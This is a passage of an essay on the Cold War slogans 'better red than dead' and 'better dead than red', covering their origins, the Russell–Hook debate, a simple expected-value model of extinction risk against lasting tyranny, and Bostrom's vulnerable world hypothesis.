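# Extinction or Tyranny: How People Weigh Survival Against Freedom, and What It Means for AI Risk

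## The choice between extinction and tyranny

Some people would rather risk human extinction than live under a political system they fear, and others would accept that system in order to survive. The best-known slogans for these positions come from the Cold War, when many people thought a nuclear war could kill everyone. "Better red than dead" meant that Communist rule, however bad, was preferable to such a war, while people who said "better dead than red" would accept the war, or at least the risk of it, to avoid Communist rule. The same disagreement now exists over artificial intelligence, between people who fear that AI could kill everyone and people who fear the powers a government might claim in order to prevent that.

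Both attitudes can apply to any tyranny, not just Communism. On the survival-first view, people should accept tyranny if the only alternative is extinction. On the freedom-first view, tyranny can be bad enough to justify risking extinction, or even preferring it.

### Where the slogans came from

"Better dead than red" is the older of the two in print, and it began as a joke. An article on the etymology site Word Histories, *better red than dead*, traces it to July 1930, when The Nation, an American weekly, responded to a speech by John Edgerton, president of the National Association of Manufacturers. Edgerton had boasted that morning prayers in his factory raised output, and that he screened job applicants for "dangerous ideas". The Nation replied that prayer might then replace work entirely during the current unemployment, and that the country could bury any workers who starved under the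 epitaph "Better Dead than Red". Nuclear weapons did not yet exist, and nobody seems to have adopted the phrase. The next example Word Histories found is from September 1959, when the Associated Press quoted a woman at a Chicago rally against a visit by the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev.

Many accounts treat the English phrase "better dead than red" as a translation of the German "lieber tot als rot" and credit it to Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, but the evidence for this is thin. In *Better Dead Than Red*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Victor (2008) collected these claims and traced several to Radio Werwolf, a station that Goebbels set up in April 1945 to urge Germans to fight to the end. Some websites reported that the station used the phrase, but Victor found nothing to show that Goebbels coined it. Word Histories reports that the Oxford English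 Dictionary has no evidence that the German version came before the English one. Nazis in the Austrian city of Graz did chant a similar slogan, "better dead than red-white-red", in 1938, but it was aimed at the Austrian flag and the chancellor's motto "red-white-red till we're dead", not at communism.

The evidence is firmer from July 1958, when North Rhine-Westphalia, West Germany's populous industrial state, held an election. The press had billed the vote as a test of Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's decision to accept tactical atomic weapons. On 7 July the Akron Beacon Journal, an Ohio newspaper, reported that the socialists had campaigned along lines "sometimes described as 'better Red than dead'". This is the earliest clearly political use that Word Histories found. Political Dictionary's *Better Red Than Dead* gives 5 July instead, but that item is an advice column about a parakeet with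 lipstick on its head, so it counts only if the headline was a pun on a phrase that readers already knew. It may have been, because in August the Oakland Tribune called "better red than dead" a popular phrase that had lost its appeal.

The opposite slogan surfaced in the same election. At the 1958 congress of the SED, East Germany's ruling Communist party, a speaker explaining Adenauer's victory called "lieber tot als rot" the election slogan of the chancellor's Christian Democrats (SED, 1958). The speaker repeated a rumour that someone had invented it in the bishop's palace in Essen, and got a laugh by adding that bishops are not so keen on dying themselves. This was a political opponent repeating hearsay, so the speech is weak evidence of who coined the phrase, but it shows that the German version was in circulation by then. West German disarmament campaigners used the reverse, "lieber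 rot als tot". Victor cites a 1981 cartoon strip in which one person paints that slogan on a wall, another crosses it out and writes the inversion, and a third crosses out both and writes "lieber weder noch" (better neither).

English speakers often credit "better red than dead" to the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Time, the American magazine, attached it to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, the British movement he helped to found. Russell denied that the slogan was his. In Russell (1961), *Has Man a Future?*, he credited it to "West German friends of peace" and guessed that some Russians had a counterpart, "Better capitalists than corpses". In a letter of December 1961, he blamed the American columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop for the attribution and dated their article to 1955, according to BRACERS's *Record Detail for 30611* (2014), an entry in the catalogue of the Russell Archives,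 though the archivist suspects that he had the year wrong.

Russell's position was in dispute before the first known printing of the slogan. BRACERS's *Record Detail for 121344* (2012) summarises a letter from May 1958, seven weeks before the Akron article, in which he complained that Time had distorted his views on the "Red or Dead" alternatives, though the wording may be the cataloguer's. He did accept a narrow version of the idea, writing that year that Communist domination would be the lesser evil if the only other possibility were the extinction of the human race.

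Most of these early records describe another camp's views. The Nation was mocking an employer, an East German Communist was attacking the Christian Democrats, and Time was characterising Russell. People who coin or repeat a slogan and attribute it to their opponents have little reason to state the opposing view carefully, which may be part of why both phrases blur so many distinctions.

### Four questions in one

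A person who says "better dead than red" might be talking only about himself. *Better Dead Than Red* (Goranson, 2008), an earlier message in the same mailing-list exchange, quotes a book on Germany in which a man admits in May 1959 that he would "sooner be dead than red". He was saying that he would die rather than submit, not that anyone else should, and plenty of people who would never start a war could say the same.

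Whether my country should fight is a different matter, because a government that goes to war decides for citizens who disagree and for children who have no say. Still, in most wars some people die defending a country that others go on living in. Russell made this point about Patrick Henry, the American revolutionary remembered for "Give me Liberty, or give me Death". Russell thought these words were entirely proper then, because Henry's death might have won liberty for other Americans, but indefensible as an argument for nuclear war, which could leave nobody to enjoy the liberty.

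Nuclear weapons also meant that the decision affected people outside the countries involved. Someone can believe that a nation may fight for its independence but may not put humanity at risk to do so. Russell argued on behalf of neutral countries that, whatever right a country has to defend its own form of government, it has no right to kill millions of people in India and Africa "who wish only to be let alone". Before the twentieth century, a government hardly had to consider this, since no war it could start would have threatened everyone.

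Finally, there is the question of whether extinction is better than tyranny, which compares the two outcomes without considering their probabilities. Few people have publicly answered yes, but Russell believed that he had heard Eleanor Roosevelt do so during a BBC discussion of nuclear policy. In a passage of his autobiography reproduced on the website *Bertrand Russell Quotes*, he recalled his horror at her stating that she would prefer the destruction of the human race to its succumbing to Communism. This is Russell's account, and a horrified listener could easily remember "I would run the risk" as "I would prefer the result", which is a very different claim. Someone who thinks extinction much worse than any tyranny may still accept a one per cent chance of extinction to stay free, just as people who very much want to live accept the risk of driving on motorways.

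### What counts as extinction and as tyranny

Extinction means the death of all human beings. A war that killed most people would not be extinction, and Cold War writers who spoke of "the end of civilisation" often left it unclear whether they meant extinction or a war that some people would survive.

Tyranny here means totalitarian rule, in which the state permits no opposition and tries to control thought and private life as well as politics. This is narrower than dictatorship. A general who jails his rivals but does not care what people read, believe or say at home is a dictator but not a totalitarian.

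An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's prospects, either through extinction or through an irreversible bad state of the world. A regime or set of values is locked in when nobody can change it, so that it lasts indefinitely. Extinction is always an existential catastrophe, but tyranny is one only if it is locked in. The word "red" in the slogans covers both a Communist government that falls after forty years and one that never falls, and a reasonable person might give opposite answers in the two cases.

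### A simple model

These judgements can be combined in a short calculation that values extinction at 0, a free future at 1 and a future of lasting tyranny at t. If t is 0.5, a future of lasting tyranny is half as good as a free one. If t is 0, it is as bad as extinction, and if t is negative, it is worse than extinction.

There are two options. Resisting brings extinction with probability p and otherwise freedom. Submitting brings tyranny, which later gives way to freedom with probability r. The expected value of an option is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up:

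Resisting: (p × 0) + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − p

Submitting: (r × 1) + (1 − r) × t = r + (1 − r)t

Resisting has the higher expected value when 1 − p is greater than r + (1 − r)t, which rearranges to:

p < (1 − r)(1 − t)

Both sides of this inequality are expected losses relative to a free future. Resisting loses everything with probability p. Submitting loses 1 − t, the difference in value between freedom and tyranny, but only if the tyranny never ends, which has probability 1 − r.

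Suppose r is 0.6, so tyranny is somewhat more likely than not to end. Someone who sets t at 0.5 should resist only if the risk of extinction is below 0.2. At t = 0 the limit rises to 0.4, and at t = −1, where lasting tyranny is as bad as freedom is good, it rises to 0.8. The table also covers two other values of r.

| Chance that tyranny ends (r) | Highest acceptable p if t = 0.5 | if t = 0 | if t = −1 |
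|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lock-in) | 0.5 | anything short of certainty | any risk, even certain extinction |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured t, and it isn't obvious that anyone could.

The arithmetic separates disagreements about values from disagreements about facts, a distinction the slogans hide. Two people can agree that resistance carries a 30 per cent risk of extinction and that tyranny has a 60 per cent chance of ending, yet one submits because she sets t at 0.5 and the other resists because he sets it at 0. They disagree about how bad tyranny is, not about any fact. Another pair might agree about how bad it is and disagree only about how long it would last.

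People who put survival first can still accept a good deal of risk to avoid tyranny. With r at 0.6, a person who sets t at 0.5 would choose tyranny over certain extinction, but would accept up to a one-in-five risk of extinction to avoid tyranny. Taking "better dead than red" literally requires an extreme position. Even someone who sets t at −1 gives submission a value of 0.2, which is better than extinction's 0, because the tyranny will probably end. At that r, certain extinction is the better option only if t is below −1.5. Any negative t is enough only under lock-in, where r is 0.

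The model leaves out several things, some of which would raise the acceptable risk and others lower it. In the model, freedom regained after a century of tyranny is worth as much as freedom never lost. Counting the years lost before recovery, and the people who lived and died in them, would make submission less attractive and raise the acceptable risk.

It also assumes that resistance, if it does not kill everyone, ends in freedom. Russell thought this plainly false of nuclear war, whose survivors could at the very best expect "very tight governmental despotisms" and strict rationing. If resistance leads with probability q to the same tyranny as submission, with the same chance of ending, the limit on p shrinks to (1 − q)(1 − r)(1 − t). With q at 0.5, the limit in the worked case falls from 0.4 to 0.2. If q is close to 1, resistance is barely better than submission and justifies hardly any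 risk of extinction.

The last omission is harder to fix by adding another variable. Some people believe that a duty rules out one of the options entirely, such as a duty not to gamble with the lives of the whole species or not to hand a population over to a totalitarian state. Someone with the first duty would refuse to resist even if p were very small, and someone with the second would refuse to submit even if r were 0.99. Changing the estimates would not change either person's choice, because neither is comparing expected values.

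## The case for putting survival first

Russell, who thought Communist domination was a lesser evil than extinction, debated nuclear war with the philosopher Sidney Hook in 1958 in The New Leader, an American anti-Communist weekly. The magazine printed an article by Russell with a rejoinder by Hook in May, and another exchange between them in July. BRACERS's *Record Detail for 84936* (2004) lists the July articles as Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats".

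Russell put survival first even though he disliked Communism. A visit to Russia in 1920 had repelled him, and *Russell's Anti-Communist Rhetoric Before and After Stalin's Death* (Hayhurst, 1991) quotes a 1952 pamphlet in which he rated the Soviet Union worse for liberty than Nazi Germany. When he set out his argument at length in 1961, he was willing to assume that Communism was as bad as its worst enemies said.

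### Why extinction comes last

Russell's main premise was that tyranny, unlike extinction, eventually ends. He wrote that people had in time reformed or swept away the many dreadful tyrannies of the past, and that "while men continue to exist, improvement is possible". He applied this to both sides, so a convinced Stalinist who thought capitalism intolerable had the same reason to prefer a capitalist world to extinction.

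In the model above, this is a claim about r, the chance that tyranny ends. Submission is better than certain extinction whenever r + (1 − r)t is greater than 0, which rearranges to r > −t/(1 − t). If lasting tyranny is as bad as freedom is good (t = −1), submission is better when tyranny is more likely than not to end. If it is four times as bad (t = −4), the chance of its ending has to exceed 0.8. Russell's argument can therefore hold even if life under tyranny is not worth living, provided the tyranny has a good enough chance of ending. His evidence was that past tyrannies had ended, but none of them ruled the whole world, and whether a global one would also end is open to dispute.

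*Quick and the Dead*, a contribution to the same Cold War debate, makes the much stronger claim that having no world could never be better than having one, however bad. If so, t can never be negative. It is hard to see how anyone could know this, since the claim covers every imaginable world, including one where everybody suffers constantly and nobody can die. Russell's version is easier to defend because it allows that some tyrannies might be worse than nothing while they last.

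The same piece makes a better argument, close to Russell's point about Patrick Henry. It argues that a person may choose death only so that others can live, and nobody can do that by helping to kill the whole species. This counts against people who say they would prefer extinction itself, but not against someone who accepts a small risk of extinction in the hope that everyone will end up free.

Russell's objection on behalf of neutral countries was partly about consent. In 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union had both said they were ready for nuclear war rather than accept a Berlin settlement they disliked, and he asked whether democracy required them to get the neutral countries' agreement first. People not yet born have no say either, but their case is stranger because they will never exist if the war happens.

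A defender of freedom can reply that the neutrals have not agreed to live under world Communism either, and that a government that submits on their behalf is also deciding for them. That seems right, so consent alone does not settle the matter. Survival still has the stronger case, because people living under a tyranny can try to undo a decision made without them.

George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed containing Soviet expansion after the Second World War, reached the same conclusion as the peace campaigners. *Civil Defense*, an article that disagreed with him, reports that he told the New York Times Magazine it was better to be "Red than dead". The article objects that the United States had so far managed to be neither, and it does not report what qualifications Kennan attached. His endorsement at least shows that someone could spend years working out how to resist Soviet power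 and still put survival first.

### Russell's earlier threats of war

Ten years before the exchange with Hook, Russell had wanted the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war. Only the United States had atomic bombs then, and he hoped to use that advantage while it lasted. In 1946 the Americans proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have owned the world's uranium and run its atomic plants, but the Soviet Union refused. Hayhurst reports that at least twelve times between 1945 and 1949, Russell proposed pressuring Moscow to accept international control. As early as October 1945, he wrote that if the Soviet Union would not join an international confederation, a pretext for war "would not be difficult to find".

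*Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, an article in a journal of Russell studies, argues that this was a conditional threat, meant to secure an agreement that would make war unnecessary, though many people have described it as a call for preventive war. The article contrasts Russell with the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly asked why the United States should bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow when it could do so today. Unlike von Neumann, Russell offered Moscow a way to avoid the attack.

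The distinction is real, but it matters less if the person making the threat expects a refusal, because they have then accepted a large chance of having to fight. In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Russell defended his proposal of late 1948 by saying that the Soviet Union might well have given way. Yet in May of that year he had written to Walter Marseille, an American professor, in a letter that Hayhurst quotes, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war", adding that he hoped he was wrong.

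Even so, his two positions are more consistent than they seem, because the weapons had changed. As Russell later put it, atomic bombs could destroy cities but could not exterminate a scattered rural population. A war in 1948 would have been horrific, but it would hardly have endangered the species, and the threat of war was meant to prevent an arms race that eventually would. The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini dropped radioactive dust on a Japanese fishing boat well outside the declared danger zone, and Russell came to believe that a war with such weapons might kill everyone. A person whose opinion of Communism never changed could have favoured the threat in 1948 and rejected it in 1958 because p, the risk of extinction, had risen.

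But in 1952, three years after the Soviet test, Russell was still writing that he would resist the spread of Soviet tyranny to the West "at almost any cost", and in 1953 that the West must accept a Soviet challenge "at whatever cost". He may have meant any cost short of extinction, which he did not yet expect. Stalin, whom he considered insane and wholly evil, died in March 1953, a year before the Bikini test. Because the two events were so close together, nobody can say how much of Russell's change of mind came from a greater fear of war and how much from a lesser fear of Soviet rule.

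His argument from consent is hard to reconcile with his earlier position. An atomic war in 1948 would have killed vast numbers of Soviet citizens, who had no more say in their government's rejection of the Baruch Plan than Indians had in the quarrel over Berlin. Under his 1961 principle, he would have had to justify putting them at risk. He was therefore consistent about extinction but not about who may be made to bear the risk of war. He later called the proposal "the worst thing" he had ever said.

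### Would readiness to submit invite blackmail?

A government that announces it would rather submit than fight gives its enemies a reason to threaten it. Hook (1962) imagined a Communist state with a nuclear monopoly ordering a country to hand over its resistance movement or be destroyed. Russell himself had made a similar point in a 1946 essay quoted in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, where he warned that appeasement encourages ever greater demands, until one seems intolerable and the appeaser suddenly fights. On this account, readiness to submit could cause the war it was meant to avoid.

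The objection has force even for someone who puts survival first. Suppose a government known to be willing to submit has a 50 per cent chance of receiving an ultimatum, while one that has promised to fight has a 5 per cent chance. If t is 0.5 and r is 0.6, submitting loses 0.2 relative to a free future. If fighting carries a 30 per cent risk of extinction, it loses 0.3 on average. The expected loss is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, under the first policy and 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.015, under the second, even if the government keeps its promise to fight.

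So a person who would rather submit once the ultimatum arrives may still do better by convincing the enemy beforehand that they would refuse. But the enemy can make the same calculation and conclude that the promise is a bluff. Russell acknowledged this problem when asked about his old proposal in a 1959 television interview, replying that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

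By then Russell also thought that a standoff based on threats would sooner or later fail. He wrote that the risk of war by mistake might be small on any one day but accumulates over time, and he described early-warning radar that had mistaken geese, and once the moon, for a Soviet attack. A risk of 1 per cent a year comes to about 39 per cent over fifty years and 63 per cent over a century. Russell put the actual risk much higher than that. The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow had said that some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years, and Russell saw no reason to doubt him. Snow was wrong, which suggests that Russell's estimate was also too high, although even at a risk of 1 per cent a year, ten years would usually pass without a war.

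Russell answered the charge of inviting blackmail by saying that he was not proposing that anyone submit. He declined to discuss whether "better red than dead" was valid in theory, because he thought Western governments would never adopt it and Eastern governments would never adopt its counterpart. In his view neither side could win a war, so any settlement had to leave both in existence and preserve the balance between them. He suggested that both sides jointly declare that nuclear war would be a disaster for everyone, then refrain from provocation for two years. During that time, a committee of perhaps four Western, four Eastern and four neutral members would draft proposals that gave neither side a net gain. According to Routledge's summary of his 1959 book *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, the only way to end the nuclear threat in the long run was to end war itself.

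This answers the accusation that he was recommending surrender, but it leaves open what a government should do if the other side refuses to negotiate and sends an ultimatum anyway. Disarmament also doesn't remove the problem unless somebody can enforce it, since a country that hid a few bombs would have the monopoly that Hook feared. Russell had told the House of Lords in 1945 that "paper prohibitions" were useless for this reason, and he wanted an international authority strong enough to fight a great power. To avoid the choice between submission and extinction, he therefore needed a new concentration of power, which could itself be dangerous.

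### The size of the future

Most of the arguments so far would apply even if humanity had only a few centuries left. Many people who put survival first also argue that extinction is far worse than the number of deaths suggests, because it would also prevent everything that would have come afterwards. Russell made this argument in a fable in which he pleads for the species before Osiris, the Egyptian judge of the dead. He cannot claim that human life has been happy, because most people have lived with hardship and toil since the invention of agriculture. He instead asks for a reprieve because of what people might yet achieve.

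Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, gave the argument its best-known form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the bigger difference between peace and the first war, a prediction psychologists have since tested. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because survivors of the first could rebuild civilisation, which is only a few thousand years old, on a planet that could remain habitable for perhaps another billion years.

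With 8 billion people alive, killing the last 1 per cent would add 80 million deaths, about a hundredth of the deaths in the lesser war. But suppose the survivors' descendants settled at a population of 1 billion, lived for eighty years each and lasted a million years. That would be 12.5 trillion lives, more than a thousand times as many as exist now, and those 80 million deaths would prevent all of them.

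Philosophers disagree about whether this counts as a loss. Some hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone, and that people who never exist are not deprived of anything. On that view, extinction is terrible mainly for those who die in it, and Parfit's second gap is much smaller. Some gap remains because people alive now care about their grandchildren and about projects that others would have to finish.

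A long future strengthens the case for putting survival first if the tyranny would eventually end. Suppose a tyranny lasts a thousand years, life under it is worth nothing, and 999,000 years of freedom follow. The tyranny would take up a thousandth of the future, so avoiding it would justify at most a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction. If the tyranny never ended, a long future would not strengthen the case. The tyranny would fill all the years that extinction would leave empty, so a longer future would raise the stakes on both sides equally. Someone who thinks lasting tyranny is worse than extinction should fear a long tyrannical future more than a short one.

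Jonathan Schell, an American journalist, reached a more absolute conclusion in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). He distinguished the death of everyone alive from the cancellation of all future generations, which he called a second death. He argued that extinction would also destroy the human world in which sacrifice and remembrance have any meaning. Schell admitted that scientists could not show that a nuclear war would kill everyone. He thought this uncertainty made no moral difference, because the stake was in effect infinite and remained so even when multiplied by a small probability.

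If Schell was right that extinction would be an infinite loss, no amount of freedom could justify any risk of it. But submitting to tyranny also carries some risk of extinction, because a world under one tyranny would still have nuclear weapons and rulers who might use them. Since both choices risk an infinite loss, anyone deciding between them still has to ask which risk is larger. Schell himself did not recommend submitting to the Soviet Union. He wanted nations to give up their arms and sovereignty together and settle disputes through a new political system.

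### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In the Cold War argument, a few governments held the means of destruction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if almost anyone could have them. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His main example is an imaginary history in which physicists found that anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. In fact, a bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to produce, but nobody knew that before doing the physics.

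The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom called its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes, the world cannot reliably solve problems that require all states to cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would use a weapon even if they would suffer greatly for it. He set the threshold for devastation at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Humanity could survive either disaster, so the probability of a black ball is not the same as the probability of extinction.

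If thousands of people could each destroy a city, punishing them afterwards would be useless, and the police would have to stop every attempt. Bostrom described an extreme form of such policing in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Computers search the recordings for signs of forbidden work and pass suspicious cases to human officers. A different kind of black ball might tempt governments rather than individuals, for instance by giving an advantage to whichever state struck first. Preventing this would require global governance strong enough to restrain great powers, much as Russell had wanted.

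Bostrom argued only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He did not recommend issuing the tags. He treated the hypothesis as one reason to develop the capacity for stronger policing and global governance, though other reasons might outweigh it, and he acknowledged that both could help a despotic regime take or keep power. Even building such a system without switching it on would be risky, because someone else might later switch it on.

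Unlike in the trade Russell faced, nobody is demanding submission, and the surveillance might stay under democratic control. Suppose the surveillance would remove an extinction risk of p but bring permanent tyranny with probability s. It is worth having if p is greater than s(1 − t). If t is 0.5 and the chance of permanent tyranny is one in five, the surveillance would have to remove an extinction risk of more than 10 per cent. If safeguards cut the chance of permanent tyranny to one in a hundred, removing a risk of more than 0.5 per cent would be enough. Someone who puts survival first therefore has a strong interest in limiting the power of those who run the surveillance, because reducing the chance of tyranny lowers the extinction risk needed to justify it.

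## The case for putting freedom first

The freedom-first view includes three claims that need very different evidence. The most extreme is that extinction would be better than tyranny. A more common one is that tyranny is bad enough to justify some risk of extinction, even if extinction would be worse. The third is that a country should show it is ready to run that risk, because its enemies will then neither attack nor demand surrender, and its people will stay both alive and free.

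In the model, preferring extinction to submission means giving submission a value below 0. Accepting some risk of extinction requires only believing that freedom is better than lasting tyranny and that tyranny might last. Many people who put survival first hold both beliefs, so their disagreement with people who put freedom first is about how much risk to accept. The argument for visible readiness is mainly a prediction about how an enemy will behave, and someone who would submit rather than face certain extinction could still believe it.

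### Hook's argument for readiness

Sidney Hook relied mainly on the argument for readiness. Before his exchange with Russell in The New Leader, he wrote an article there called "Foreign Policy for Survival", claiming his opponents' goal as his own. Russell Archives' *Record Detail for 6733* (2004) dates it to 7 April 1958, while Russell Archives' *Record Detail for 84935* (2004) gives 12 May for almost the same title. It is more likely to have first appeared in April, since the magazine wrote to Russell about it on 10 April.

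Hook (1962), a contribution to a symposium in the literary magazine Partisan Review, gives the reasoning behind the prediction. Soviet leaders believed that history had chosen them to save mankind, so they expected to win without a war and did not want one. They would start one only if they were sure of an easy victory, and they could hardly be sure while they doubted the loyalty of their own people and, even more, that of the nations they held captive. Hook concluded that there would be no all-out war as long as the free world had the strength and the will to resist.

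Hook expected the Communists to use every other means, including subversion, economic competition and diplomacy, and he wanted the West to answer in kind. But he approved of the West's renunciation of preventive war and called its military task a "holding action". The West would stay strong but never start a war to free anyone, and would wait for the peoples of the Communist world to free themselves.

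This is why Hook called the choice between nuclear war and surrender "patently absurd". He took the situation in 1962 as proof, because the West had neither fought nor surrendered. He thought the balance of terror could last for some time, until both sides disarmed under a system of controls. He insisted on controls because the Soviet Union had recently prepared nuclear tests while claiming to observe a test moratorium.

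That both disasters had been avoided so far is weaker proof than Hook suggested. It shows that they could be avoided, but not that the risk was low. In October 1962, the two powers came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The article *Civil Defense* agreed with Hook that the United States could avoid both disasters, but was more careful. According to *Civil Defense*, the choice had not been serious while the United States had a nuclear monopoly, but doubts arose in the late 1950s, around the time the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, about whether it would become serious.

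Hook's prediction also covers only wars that somebody decides to start, not the false alarms that worried Russell. In the earlier example, a promise to fight led to an expected loss of 0.015, compared with 0.1 for a known willingness to submit. Suppose that staying armed also brings a risk of an accidental war that kills everyone, and that submitting brings no such risk. Readiness loses its advantage once the accident risk reaches about 8.6 per cent over the whole period, which is less than 0.2 per cent a year if the period is fifty years. At 1 per cent a year, readiness would be a much worse policy than submitting, even if it deterred almost every deliberate attack.

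Readiness could also frighten an enemy into striking first. Hook did not believe "in the least" that the Kremlin feared Western aggression. He argued that every Western move since 1945 had been defensive, and that the United States had offered to give up its atomic monopoly when it could have used the monopoly to make threats, "as Bertrand Russell urged". This is decent evidence of what Western governments intended, but much weaker evidence of what Soviet leaders believed, and a decision to strike first out of fear would depend on their beliefs.

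### How surrender could end in both

Hook warned that if the West disarmed alone, it might end up "both Red and Dead". Some of his opponents hoped that people could resist Communism as they had resisted Hitler under occupation. Hook gave three reasons to doubt this. Resistance movements against Hitler had benefited from the existence of countries that were still free or still fighting him. A Communist dictatorship would also set up a fake underground to find and destroy the real one. And if it had the only nuclear weapons, it could issue the ultimatum described earlier, to hand over the resistance or be destroyed.

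Hook used the ultimatum to catch his opponents in a contradiction. Anyone who had urged disarmament because nobody could survive a nuclear attack would have the same reason to hand over the resistance. He imagined them telling the fighters that they would die anyway if the rockets came, and that the truly heroic thing was to give themselves up to save the women and children. So people who surrendered to live would have to keep surrendering, and any community that stopped could still be destroyed.

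To put this into the model, let u be the chance of extinction after submission. Resisting then has the higher expected value when:

p < 1 − (1 − u)(r + (1 − r)t)

With t at 0.5 and r at 0.6, the highest acceptable risk of extinction from resisting is 20 per cent if submission carries no such risk, 28 per cent if submission carries a 10 per cent risk, and 44 per cent if it carries a 30 per cent risk. Even a person who cared only about avoiding extinction would resist if resisting were less likely to cause extinction than submitting.

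Hook's ultimatum is poor evidence that u was large, though. The monopoly he described could destroy "any region on earth", so the people who refused might die, but the rest of humanity would survive. A government that already had tanks in the streets would also rarely need a nuclear weapon against partisans. Submission would risk extinction only through some other danger, such as a war between rival Communist powers. Such a war was plausible, since Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, when both countries had the bomb.

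Hook's point about outside help is stronger, because it is about r, the chance that tyranny ends. Russell thought that tyrannies end in time, and Hook partly agreed, calling it the West's "best hope" that people under Communism would win their freedom. But Hook expected the example of a free society abroad to help them by unsettling the regime and encouraging citizens who still loved freedom. If every country submitted, that help would vanish. Someone who puts r at 0.6 for a tyranny with free neighbours might put it at 0.2 for one without any. With t at 0.5 and u back at 0, that change raises the highest acceptable risk from 0.2 to 0.4.

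Russell had said that improvement is possible as long as people exist. Hook argued that people must also be able to give or withhold their consent to how they are governed. He admitted that the democracies contained many injustices, but thought that people who kept this freedom could remove them with courage and persistence. On this view, a free society can correct its mistakes, including bad foreign policies, but a people who make the mistake of submitting may lose the means to correct it.

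### Accepting a risk of extinction

Hook also thought that if deterrence failed and war came, fighting it could be right. This was partly because he thought it "the sheerest dogmatism" to predict that a nuclear war would destroy all life and civilisation, when much would depend on what people did before and during it. In the model's terms, he thought p was well below 1 even if war broke out.

Another contributor to the Partisan Review symposium replied that the issues at stake justify a nuclear war only if the way to defend a civilisation is to destroy it. This objection would be decisive if destruction were certain, but Hook denied that it was. Still, even a small risk of extinction means a large expected loss of life. About 3 billion people were alive in 1962, so a 1 per cent risk of killing them all amounted to 30 million expected deaths, not counting anyone who would have lived later.

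How much risk seemed tolerable also depended on where a person lived. A European contributor to the 1962 symposium *The Cold War and the West* wrote that people in Britain and Western Europe could not treat nuclear war as an instrument of policy, because a war beyond the tactical scale would destroy their own habitat, whatever happened elsewhere. Someone there could accept Hook's doubts about human extinction and still expect everyone they knew to die.

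Hook's other reason was moral. He asked what the people who had died fighting Hitler would say to survivors who gave in to Stalin's successors. Their deaths had been no less horrible than those in a nuclear war, and they could ask why anyone had expected them to fight "evils *you* find perfectly tolerable to live under". Hook thought anyone who praised the war against Hitler but urged surrender to the Kremlin was mocking the dead. He considered the two regimes comparable, and wrote that Budapest, where Soviet troops had crushed an uprising in 1956, was as bad as Warsaw.

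This argument works against anyone who says that only survival matters, since they would have had to recommend surrender to Hitler too. It is weaker against Russell's position. Someone can choose tyranny over extinction without finding tyranny tolerable, and can say that the soldiers of 1944 were right to fight because so many people would live to benefit. Hook anticipated this reply and said there was reason to doubt that a nuclear war would kill everyone, so the disagreement again depends on the size of p.

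Hook extended his comparison with Nazi rule by arguing that submission can also be deadly. Six million Jews, he wrote, had gone to their deaths "submissively" without making their killers any more humane, and he contrasted them with the fighters of the Warsaw Ghetto. The description is unfair, because Jews also rose up in other ghettos and in death camps, and most victims had no realistic way to fight. Obeying a tyrant does not guarantee survival, but the Nazis had set out to kill every Jew they could reach, and Hook gave no reason to think that the Soviet Union of 1962 planned anything similar for the countries it might conquer.

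*Liberty or Death*, an article in Worldview, an American journal of ethics and foreign affairs, criticized Kennan for a different reason. It agreed that a religious conscience must reject the possible destruction of the human race, but objected that Kennan had turned this into an absolute either-or, although he rejected that kind of morality whenever he discussed foreign aid, colonialism or the rest of the Cold War. The criticism is fair if Kennan meant that no risk of extinction, however small, could be justified, since every nuclear-armed country was already running one. It does not apply if he meant only that extinction is the worse of the two outcomes.

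### Preferring extinction itself

The best argument for preferring extinction is that totalitarian rule destroys what makes human life worth preserving. A government that controls what people read, say and believe may keep them alive but take away their ability to judge or refuse. If survival matters because of what people can think, choose and become, it might be worth nothing once they can do none of these things.

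Hook sometimes wrote as if he believed this. He called the defendants at the Moscow Trials, the 1930s show trials where Stalin's former comrades confessed to invented crimes, "pitiful, brain-washed creatures who once were men". The American Spectator's *Sidney Hook* (1984) quotes another of his lines, that staying alive as a jackal is better than dying as a lion only "for jackals, not men". He added that a life worthy of a human being consists of more than survival. But these remarks are about how a person should live or die, and he doesn't rank human extinction above Communist rule in any of them.

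Hook could hardly have believed that Communist rule made everyone less than human, because his strategy relied on some of the people living under it continuing to love freedom and eventually winning it. One of his examples of Soviet oppression is also evidence against that idea. He complained that no Soviet writer had publicly defended the disgraced Boris Pasternak, whom the authorities had forced to decline the Nobel Prize in 1958. But Pasternak had written *Doctor Zhivago*, the novel that got him into trouble, after decades of Soviet rule.

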